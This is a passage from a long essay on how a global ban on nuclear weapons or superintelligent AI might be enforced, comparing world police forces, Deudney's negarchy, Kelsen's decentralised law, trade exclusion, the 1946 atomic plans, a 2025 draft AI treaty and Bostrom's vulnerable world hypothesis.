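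Troop numbers also matter little when one side has nuclear weapons. Culbertson's arithmetic could help keep a nuclear ban in place after everyone had disarmed, but it couldn't disarm a nuclear power that refused. Under an AI ban that left national arsenals alone, it would hardly apply to the strongest states. Spreading out supply is also difficult, because the few countries that make most of the advanced equipment a modern force needs are the ones it would have most trouble stopping if they broke the ban.

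### The choice of strategy

Even a force with a narrow charter and secure supplies needs a strategy. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling warned against expecting an ideal strategy for an international military authority in a disarmed world, since he thought it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He left open how the force would relate to the political authority above it, and mentioned that a distrustful political authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

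Schelling noted that political sensitivities stopped NATO from acknowledging certain contingencies and planning for them. A world force would have this problem with nearly everything it planned, because every possible enemy would be one of its members. For example, its staff would have to plan an attack on Russia while Russian diplomats sat on the council that approved the staff's budget.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* adopts Schelling's argument that any force that isn't purely ceremonial must build purposes and missions into its organisation and doctrine. The force's strategy would shape world politics so much that choosing it would become a central concern of world politics.

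An enforcer whose only task was to uphold a ban on nuclear weapons would still have to make choices that each made some countries safer and others less safe. It might bomb a suspected enrichment plant on the first credible report, or blockade the country and wait for inspectors. Early bombing would suit governments that have no nuclear industry and don't fear a mistaken raid. A long blockade would favour large countries that can feed themselves. The enforcer would also have to decide whether to threaten a violator's government and cities or only its laboratories.

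A charter can reduce this discretion by fixing the strategy beforehand, for example by forbidding attacks on anything except listed types of plant. But a violator would read the list and put its centrifuges somewhere else. Limiting the force's authority to one task therefore leaves much open to dispute, even if the force never goes beyond that task.

### An authority without enemies

Deudney notes that the early advocates of a world state saw the danger of despotism and proposed many checks and balances, but that none of these seemed strong enough to rely on. He would prefer not to build anything that needs such strong checks. He therefore proposes an authority that never has a powerful force, whereas Clark and Sohn try to restrain one.

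In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview with Luis Cabrera, Deudney (2016) explains why he thinks this is possible. He argues that states formed in the past when one group conquered its neighbours or several groups united against an outside threat. Nuclear weapons block conquest because they make it easier to destroy an opponent but harder to subdue one. And unless people colonise space, the world as a whole has no outside enemy.

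Deudney concludes that a world government need not be a world state. Centralised command over large armed forces made sense as protection when weapons were scarce and slow, but he thinks it is unnecessary and dangerous now that they are plentiful and fast. He argues that security now depends on fewer weapons being ready, more time before anyone can use them, and less concentrated control.

Since officials could still treat hidden bombs as a permanent emergency, Deudney's proposal depends heavily on limiting what the central institutions possess.

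He calls the resulting order a negarchy, after the negative power its members hold over each other. *The Philadelphian system* quotes the American politician John C. Calhoun on the difference between positive power, the power to act, and negative power, the power to prevent action. A hierarchy gives much positive power to whoever is at the top, and in an anarchy nobody can dependably stop anyone else. In a negarchy the members can block each other, and no one can command the rest.

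Deudney would begin with fissile material. He estimates that the world's fissile uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium, so governments could inventory all of it, end plutonium production and cut back enrichment. They would dismantle all deployed nuclear weapons and keep only the ability to rebuild them, at isolated and heavily fortified sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every member state, and members would monitor each other's sites. A government that wanted to use a bomb would first have to make one in view of the other members. The union's own institutions would ideally have only minimal means of violence.

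He also wants to divide the decision to use nuclear weapons so that no leader could make it alone. *Bounding Power*, his 2007 book, includes a version of this idea that Cabrera summarises in the interview. A global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release it only when certain criteria were met. States would keep the missiles, so neither a state nor the agency could launch one alone.

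Of all the safeguards in this debate, the divided code comes closest to a power that its holder can't use for anything else. The agency could stop a launch but couldn't order one, and its part of the code would be no use for collecting taxes or moving a border. It could still bargain, because a country under threat might concede a good deal to have its codes released, and somebody has to judge whether the criteria for release apply. A state that has the warheads and the engineers who built them could also presumably replace the lock eventually, so the agency could delay a launch more reliably than it could prevent one.

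Deudney wants mutual restraint without "a general enforcer of restraint", and he relies on law inside each country to enforce the rules. Member states would write parallel restraints into their own constitutions. Leaders and officials would lose part of their sovereign immunity and face personal criminal charges for breaking the rules. Drawing on Waskow's 1963 work, he adds uniform standards of policing and courts that anyone could use.

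This responds to Hamilton's argument that a union must act on individuals and not on governments. Deudney's law would reach individuals, but national police would have to arrest them. That might work against a scientist or general who broke the rules without his government's approval. It is much less likely to work against a president whom the police obey, and a president is the person most likely to order a breakout. Deudney also says the union should have explicit options for withdrawal. This keeps it from becoming a state that nobody can leave, but a government that wants a bomb could also leave.

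### The American union before 1861

Deudney's historical example of a negarchy is the United States between 1787 and 1861. In *The Philadelphian system* he argues that the union was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little autonomy. It had some features of the European state system, such as a balance of power, but differed from it fundamentally. He thinks it may be surprisingly relevant to the European Union and nuclear governance.

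The period shows that a central government can last for decades without a monopoly of force, but also what can go wrong when force is left entirely to the members. In the 1780s Massachusetts called on its militia to suppress Daniel Shays's rebellion of indebted farmers. The militia refused, and the resulting alarm increased support for a stronger union.

But fear of foreign incursion helped persuade the American states to unite. By Deudney's own argument, no outsider threatens the whole world. This makes a world authority safer, but it also removes one reason to join it.

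The way the union ended also weakens the argument. Some members tried to withdraw, the rest fought to stop them, and the country that emerged was much more like a state. *The Philadelphian system* cites the historian James McPherson's observation that "United States" was generally a plural noun before 1861 and became singular after 1865. Deudney acknowledges that the Civil War ended the system and that the union owed something to particular conditions of its time and place. The war came from a dispute about slavery, not a defect in arms control, so a nuclear union might avoid that fate. Still, when members of the best historical example defied the centre on a matter neither side would give up, the centre raised a large army and defeated them.

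A right of withdrawal would let a nuclear union avoid this choice, but a ban that has to cover everyone loses much of its point once a powerful member leaves, and the remaining members would then have to decide whether to go to war. Withdrawal is a reasonable solution for most international institutions. A member that leaves a trade agreement, for example, mostly harms its own trade.

### Craig's rejoinder

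Craig thinks that setting up and running Deudney's order would take enormous resources and political influence, and that only the United States could do it. He also points to a 2012 paper in which Deudney and G. John Ikenberry called for deeper American involvement in global institutions and for the promotion of democracy, to bring about the worldwide triumph of liberalism. Craig argues that Russia and China would see such an order as a Pax Americana, or American rule by another name, and would refuse to join it.

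Craig's precedent is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He thinks Stalin cared less about the formal design than about who would be in charge. Only the United States could then have staffed the inspectorate and provided the troops to invade a violator, so it would have controlled any international body with real power.

Craig argues that if the illiberal powers stayed out, the liberal union would have to protect itself from them. It would need an external security policy and central command over its weapons, which would make it a hierarchy. He sees two ways to avoid this. The union's supporters could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but they would then have to give up their claim that the nuclear danger is urgent. Or the United States could seek nuclear superiority and press the illiberal powers to join, which would risk war and, if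 it succeeded, create an American world state.

Part of this objection applies only to Deudney's politics, since his design of identical storage sites, mutual monitoring and divided launch codes doesn't require the members to be democracies. Craig's picture of a single hyperpower is also dated, and Deudney now describes a growing global rivalry between China and the United States. That rivalry makes it harder to dismiss every joint institution as American rule, but it doesn't make the two countries any more likely to agree on one.

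Deudney (2024) offers an alternative to American leadership. He suggests that non-nuclear countries that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons could adopt parts of his programme among themselves, then invite and pressure the nuclear states to join. But the parts he has in mind are education, ceremonies and rituals, such as oaths by national leaders, and none of these would remove warheads from any country.

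Craig also asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new regime. Deudney could reply that control of the centre matters less when the centre has so little force. This reply works well for the launch-code agency but less well for verification. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to Western inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs, and the inspectors' nationality would have mattered even if they were unarmed.

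Clark and Sohn's nationality rules suit this problem better than Deudney's limits on hardware, although they do little to restrain what a force can do. A suspicious government might find Swedish or Ceylonese commanders easier to accept than American ones. But the twelve largest states would then have to hand the world's strongest force to officers from countries they are used to outweighing. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* calls the effect a wholesale realignment of military capability and criticizes Clark and Sohn for offering no evidence that it is practicable.

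## The case for leaving force with the states

If the twelve largest states kept their armies and enforced the ban themselves, they would have nothing to hand over. Defenders of dispersed enforcement argue that a rule can bind everyone while the force behind it stays with many states. International law already works roughly this way, and the jurist Hans Kelsen gave a systematic account of how.

### Law without a central police

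In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen defines a legal order as a set of rules that attach penalties to acts and authorise someone to impose them. In a modern state, officials impose the penalties. In what he called primitive law, the injured person or a relative does, and a revenge killing that would otherwise be murder is lawful because the rule permits it. Kelsen thought international law was primitive in this sense, because a state that suffers a wrong may itself seize the wrongdoer's property or, in the last resort, go to war, and other states may help.

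On Kelsen's account, a community can have a monopoly of force without owning any weapons. A member who punishes a violation acts for the community, and a member who uses force for any other reason commits a violation. Wendt's world state has a similar monopoly, and Craig's objection that a well-armed member could still defy it applies here too. Kelsen could accept the objection, because he was explaining what makes an order legal and did not claim that it would always prevail.

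Kelsen was more worried about who judges violations than about who enforces the ban. Without a court, the injured state decides for itself that it has been wronged, the accused state disagrees, and each claims that its own use of force is lawful. In *Peace Through Law* (1944), Kelsen therefore proposed an international court whose jurisdiction no member could refuse, and left a world police force for later. He argued that national legal systems had developed in the same order, with courts appearing long before governments took over enforcing their judgments. If he was right, a global ban needs an international court well before it needs a world police force.

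### Enforcement by exclusion

In *Outcasting* (2011), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro reply to sceptics who say that international law isn't really law because nobody enforces it. They argue that the sceptics expect a legal system to use its own officials and physical force, and that some legal systems have used neither. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, so people who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment themselves with help from their friends. The medieval Church could excommunicate people, which cut them off from the sacraments and in principle from the company of other Christians.

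Hathaway and Shapiro use the word "outcasting" for enforcement that denies a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation without using force. The member states don't have to be stronger than the violator. They only have to stop dealing with it, which each can do under its own laws. But the violator must want something that the members control, and want it more than whatever it gains by breaking the rule.

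The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, met these conditions unusually well. Its parties agreed to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed not to import certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country that hadn't joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

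It's hard to say how much of this success came from exclusion. Chemical companies had developed substitutes, and from 1990 the richer parties paid into a fund that helped developing countries convert their factories. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss its deadline, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and foreign donors paid to close its plants. Nobody threatened Russia with force, but it had no strong reason to keep making the chemicals. A government that expected an illegal weapon or AI system to make it the most powerful in the world would have much more reason to break a ban, and might accept losing a lot of trade.

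### The plans of 1946

The most ambitious attempt to control a weapon without a world army came within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. The American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, how an international body could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the committee's board of consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

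The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a system in which nations ran their own atomic plants and inspectors checked them. Inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with its uranium, and the governments would be rivals with good reason to mislead them. The report instead proposed an international authority that would own or manage the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and would license safer work to national bodies. Violations would then be much easier to judge, because anyone else who ran an enrichment plant would be breaking the rule, whatever they said it was for.

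The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international authority run the dangerous nuclear plants, but it left the use of force to states. The authority would not need an army because other states would have time to respond to a violation. Its plants would be spread among several countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals had plants too. The report judged that such a government would still need something like a year to make a significant number of bombs. Other states could use that year to protest, rearm or attack, alone or together, as they chose.

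President Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties was worthless. In June 1946 he proposed punishing violators and said no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. According to Craig, he also announced that the United States would hand over no atomic material or information until a thorough inspection system was complete. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing and would probably ensure a Soviet refusal. Even without a veto, the other members would have to fight a great power to punish it.

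Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered a few days later with a plan that left enforcement almost entirely to states. Every country would renounce atomic weapons, destroy any it had within three months, and pass laws to punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to trust the Soviet Union to prosecute its own violators.

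Craig explains why both governments drew back. In February 1946 a radio report revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the American atomic programme. Truman and his advisers could not accept the risk of giving the bomb to an international agency and then finding that the Soviet Union had secretly built its own. Stalin already had an atomic project and knew that the Americans knew about it, so agreeing to Baruch's terms would have exposed him to Security Council action that he could not veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of 1946, and Craig thinks the terms allowed Washington to blame Moscow for the failure.

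Craig concludes that neither state would permanently disarm for anything less than an authoritative world government. The record only partly supports this, because both governments refused weaker arrangements but neither offered to accept a world government. By Craig's own account, the United States would have agreed to international control only if it ran the entire system. The episode shows how little the two states trusted each other, but not whether any institution could have fixed that.

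The Americans also had to give up a weapon they possessed, and Stalin had to give up one he was already building. A ban on superintelligent AI should be easier to accept because no government has such a system, although Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead in AI under their draft agreement. The absence of such a system also makes violations harder to define than they were for atomic bombs, since nobody knows at what scale of training an AI system becomes dangerous.

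### A council of two

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 centres on two bodies. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would set policy and adopt and fund the budget. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would maintain the definitions and limits, receive declarations and coordinate inspections. The council would need consensus for every proactive decision, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

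The technical body's director-general could change the limits on training or research immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. No government outside the council could block a decision. The council could invite other parties to its debates and would have to send them proposed amendments with an explanation, but the amendments would take effect once the council agreed.

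Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the two strongest AI powers would run the system jointly, so neither would have to trust an agency staffed by the other. This directly answers Stalin's question about who would run it. Each power would also keep its own verification programme, based on its existing intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both of them unfiltered. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body its own intelligence service. They note that this would be unprecedented, and expect governments that fear superintelligence to spy on each other anyway.

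National agencies would also track the chips. Each government would have 120 days to find every sizeable cluster in its territory and move it into a declared site, though owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. It would then update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Police would run sting operations against smugglers, and foreign intelligence services would check the results, mostly by looking for electricity use and heat. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues even suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a data centre.

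Governments can't do all of this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of existing chip controls, points out that American export rules assume officials can check who is using a chip after its sale, detect resale through other countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computers online, but the rules don't provide any of these abilities.

The draft would also give less warning than the Acheson-Lilienthal report promised. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in under three hours and a thousand times that limit in about four months. Scher and colleagues say that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips because people want to go on using existing AI, and it relies on good verification and the political will to act quickly.

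Judgment is the weakest part of the design, as Kelsen would have predicted. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the accused government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

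Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets up an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority could approve an inspection of anyone. The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. This council would be a better judge than a council of two, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept that thirteen other governments could send inspectors into their data centres.

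### From diplomacy to protective actions

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that suspects another of cheating first questions it. The accused must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council. The council can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

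A Protective Action may be a cyberattack that sabotages a project, the seizure of a chip cluster, or a military strike on AI hardware. The draft treats it as a last resort, so except in emergencies a government must first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the government must publish its targets and when it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or seize resources. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

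The council can recommend an action, but any party with credible evidence may act without waiting for a recommendation. Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they read as covering pre-emptive action against a threat this large and fast. This arrangement is very close to Kelsen's primitive law, in which the state that fears the injury judges the case and carries out the sentence.

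The draft makes evidence easier to find by counting any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A company that trained a translation system slightly above the limit without a permit would therefore give every party a legal ground to consider action, although any strike would still have to be proportionate. Like the rule in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, this one has the advantage that nobody has to prove intent, but the response may include bombing.

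The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise a government that went too far. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, so the limits on force are largely voluntary for the two countries that could do the most damage. The limits are real for most other governments, since a middle-sized country that bombed its neighbour's data centre could not block a finding in the same way.

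A country that leaves the agreement is still open to Protective Actions, as are countries that never joined. Before leaving, its government must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Deudney wanted his union's members to be able to leave, but Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because a single defector could build a superintelligence. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

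This design avoids a world army, and the centre's own staff could not force anyone to do anything. But the superiority requirement still applies to other states, because a coalition led by the United States and China would be far stronger than almost any other violator, and under the draft, those violators can't opt out. Neither leader would be superior to the other, so each would have to rely on the other's fear of superintelligence and of retaliation. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this would be enough, arguing that states cheat when their security is at stake and that such agreements will never bind illiberal governments.

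### Is a worse alternative an answer?

Scher and colleagues concede that the centralised chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers in their plan could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with few ways to stop them from keeping control forever. They say a halt would give the world time to set up better institutions first. They add that governments already run surveillance programmes, control exports and restrict nuclear research, and that safeguards such as multilateral controls could reduce abuse.

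The comparison is a fair reply to someone who would reject the plan and let companies race ahead. It is a weaker reply to someone who asks how much tyranny the plan might cause, or whether a less intrusive ban would be enough. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere that milder plans would fail to stop superintelligence, but that doesn't make the monitoring any safer.

The ten-person dictatorship is also in tension with Scher and colleagues' main claim. It requires a superintelligence that does what its owners want, and they think nobody is close to knowing how to build one. If they are right, the present course will probably lead to extinction or loss of control, which is worse than tyranny but is a different reason for the ban. The more strongly someone believes the case about misaligned AI, the less the comparison with a corporate dictator adds to the case for the ban.

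The halt might last for decades, and a government could misuse the monitoring system in any of those years. When the halt ended, the governments that had controlled the chips would be very well placed to decide who built the first superintelligence. The danger of concentrated power would then return, with the United States and China in the position the companies hold now. Scher and colleagues expect people to use the intervening time to create safeguards. That is possible, but neither government would have much reason to limit itself while it was in charge.

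The safeguards in the draft mostly protect governments from one another. In practice, multilateral control gives the United States and China a veto each. This would do little for a Chinese or American researcher whose own police used the agreement as a pretext for harassment, if the other government didn't object. The draft does require parties to protect whistleblowers who report violations of the ban and to offer them and their families asylum. It has no comparable protection for people accused of violating the ban, and no court to which they could appeal.

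So the reply gives a good reason to prefer the plan to an unregulated race, if one accepts the estimate of what the race would bring. It doesn't answer the charge that the plan would strengthen authoritarian governments. That would require limits on what each government may do to its own citizens in the name of the ban, which Scher and colleagues mention but don't draft.

### Certification instead of force

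*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a much milder arrangement two years earlier. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify whole jurisdictions as meeting them, while national regulators would oversee companies. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling those jurisdictions chips and other inputs. The proposal is modeled on bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering and leaves it to governments and banks to treat those countries with more caution.

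Sanctions usually fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. To give states a reason to enforce, Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should keep its certificate only if its own laws require the trade restrictions. A government that did not restrict trade with a violator would then risk losing its own access to the market, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, add that a few major countries could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in the rest.

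This is outcasting, but it could reach further than the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in the banned chemicals and some products that contained them. If companies use AI to design, make or ship most goods, a ban on goods whose supply chains embody AI comes close to a general embargo, and the body that grants the certificates gains leverage over a country's whole economy. A trade penalty can therefore be a form of general coercive power even without military force. Trager and colleagues seem to recognise the danger, since they want the board to represent states with and without advanced AI and to guard against use of the organisation for political ends outside its mandate.

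The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for military and intelligence purposes, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules outside the leading powers, notes that the EU's AI Act also exempts purely military systems and that similar exemptions recur across its sample. A certification scheme could therefore improve companies' behaviour while a government laboratory did what the companies could not. That may be acceptable for safety standards, which do some good even if a few countries ignore them, but not for a ban that a single violator could ruin.

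Two later proposals moved towards an outright ban but still depended on states, and neither included an international force. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have each state prohibit AI systems, including military ones, above a limit and regularly test its ability to halt a training run in an emergency. States would report suspected violators to the Security Council, and the parties would only promise to negotiate an international agency. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an agency a larger role. Chips would report their use directly to it, and the limits it agreed with member states would become law in each of them. Export controls would keep advanced hardware from countries that stayed out.

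### What governments have proposed

No certification body exists, though governments have some of the parts it would need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policy, assesses countries partly on whether their accreditation bodies belong to mutual-recognition arrangements and whether their governments have signed agreements on AI regulation with other countries. These arrangements could let one regulator trust another's certificate, but they don't commit anyone to punish a country without a certificate.

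The closest example of enforcement by exclusion comes from the United States. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended the rules to other countries where buyers might pass the chips on. In 2026 it also applied its licensing power to AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, one company suddenly needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, and it switched them off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in time. The government later exempted some trusted partners and the company's own foreign employees, and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

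This shows that a state whose companies control something everyone wants can enforce a rule far beyond its borders without soldiers or an international body. Dispersed enforcement can also leave countries without such companies with little control over the outcome. Foreign users lost the models because of an American decision in which their governments had no vote, and no common rule required the United States to use that power for a purpose they shared.

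After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese government calls it simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The channel fits the beginning of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which includes hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take at once. The later stages, which include advance notice of large training runs and then a negotiated limit on them, would require far more of both governments.

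Neither government has publicly offered to go that far. In the same week, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The agreement applies to companies and creates no duties between states. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for coordination and sharing technology. No government appears to have proposed an international body with the power to enforce a limit on AI training through inspectors, trade penalties or force.

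## How much coercion the ban itself demands

Plans for a central force and plans that leave force with the states both assume that somebody can find the violators. According to the means step, finding them takes intelligence services and police, but how much of each is needed depends mostly on what a violator needs. If the banned thing requires a rare metal and a very large factory, inspectors and customs officers can do most of the detection. If it requires only things that every household owns, the enforcer has to watch every household.

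### If anyone could make a bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the household case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes".

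A government that learned of the discovery could first try to keep it secret. It would have to close physics departments without saying why, and the dismissed physicists would try to work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, the government could try to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that it would punish possession harshly, perhaps with execution on the spot, and would pay informants and raid homes. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in his pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

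A ban on setting off nuclear explosions is very narrow, and nearly everyone would support it. But if people could make nuclear explosives from ingredients found in every kitchen, enforcing the ban would mean monitoring every home, which could require something close to a police state.

Bostrom generalises the example into the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, states can't reliably solve their gravest coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of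 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The point at which ordinary policing fails also depends on how much damage one violation does. Societies survive the murders that police fail to prevent. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that killed billions, one successful group anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. A ban needs extreme surveillance only when the ingredients are common and the world can tolerate very few violations.

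### Policing people and restraining states

Bostrom distinguishes two capacities that the world lacks. Preventive policing is a state's ability to stop anyone in its territory, including people whom no punishment deters, from committing a highly illegal act. Global governance is the ability to make states cooperate when their vital security interests give them strong reasons not to.

Some dangers call for a global authority but not for closer surveillance of citizens. Suppose a nuclear first strike could reliably destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Each nuclear power would then have a reason to strike before its rival did, and watching its own citizens more closely wouldn't help. Bostrom suspects that closer surveillance might even make things worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. The remedy is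 an authority that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspects them as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm.

Easy nukes would call for policing in every country. If one malicious person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger the rest of the world. Bostrom says this would be unacceptable even if the state refused because its constitution protected privacy. Somebody would then have to compel that state, so this danger could require the power both to police individuals and to compel states.

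To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews the pictures and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the system at that price today.

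He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. This supports the conversion step, since a system for catching bomb-makers would also catch burglars, and presumably anyone else its operators were looking for.

Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world gives a "pro tanto" reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing and to favour a global regime capable of decisive action. He gives no overall verdict, because he sets most of the objections aside. He does not recommend building the Panopticon, and his practical suggestions are much milder. They include background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

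He also limits the purposes for which the argument supports more power. The police need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global institution needs to settle only disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved. This is a version of limited authority, but it limits only the institution's purposes. An institution that could reliably stop every state and individual from doing one thing would have almost unlimited capability.

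Most of Bostrom's paper concerns a general ability to cope with any dangerous invention, including ones that nobody has foreseen. A single prohibition has a known target, so its enforcer can look for whatever that target requires. Bostrom says that restricting materials and equipment is a great way to reduce some threats, but that it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. His argument therefore strongly supports the need for general coercive power in the case of easy nukes, but supports it much more weakly for a ban whose inputs are scarce.

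### Real nuclear weapons

Real nuclear bombs need fissile material, which only large, costly plants can make. Bostrom points out that more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one. The basic physics has been in textbooks for most of that time, but nobody had to monitor physics students around the clock, because they couldn't build a bomb without fissile material.

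The choke point also gives inspectors a manageable number of sites to visit. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors somewhat over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Finding undeclared plants is harder and partly depends on intelligence work, but agents looking for an enrichment plant can ignore nearly every building in the world.

Scarcity reduces the need for preventive policing far more than the need for power over states. A private citizen can't build an enrichment plant unnoticed, but a government can build one and have its own police guard it. India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea got it after leaving. With a good choke point, the enforcer therefore has to restrain a few governments instead of billions of people. This greatly weakens the claim that a ban needs a police apparatus reaching everyone, but it does little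 to weaken the superiority step, because the remaining violators are governments with armies.

Technology can also make a choke point less effective. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could use less energy and a smaller plant. If this method became cheap enough, an enrichment plant might look like any small factory, and inspectors would have to visit a great many of them. Even a nuclear ban gives the enforcer some reason to care about research.

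### AI chips and shrinking training runs

A ban on AI training would be harder to enforce than a ban on real nuclear weapons, but easier than a ban on "easy nukes". The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. But chips are much easier to move than an enrichment plant, and they have many legal uses.

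Chips are easier to find when more of them are in one place. Scher and colleagues think finding a data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of sixteen unmonitored chips is well within that last range, and they chose it partly because they thought lower limits would be increasingly infeasible to enforce.

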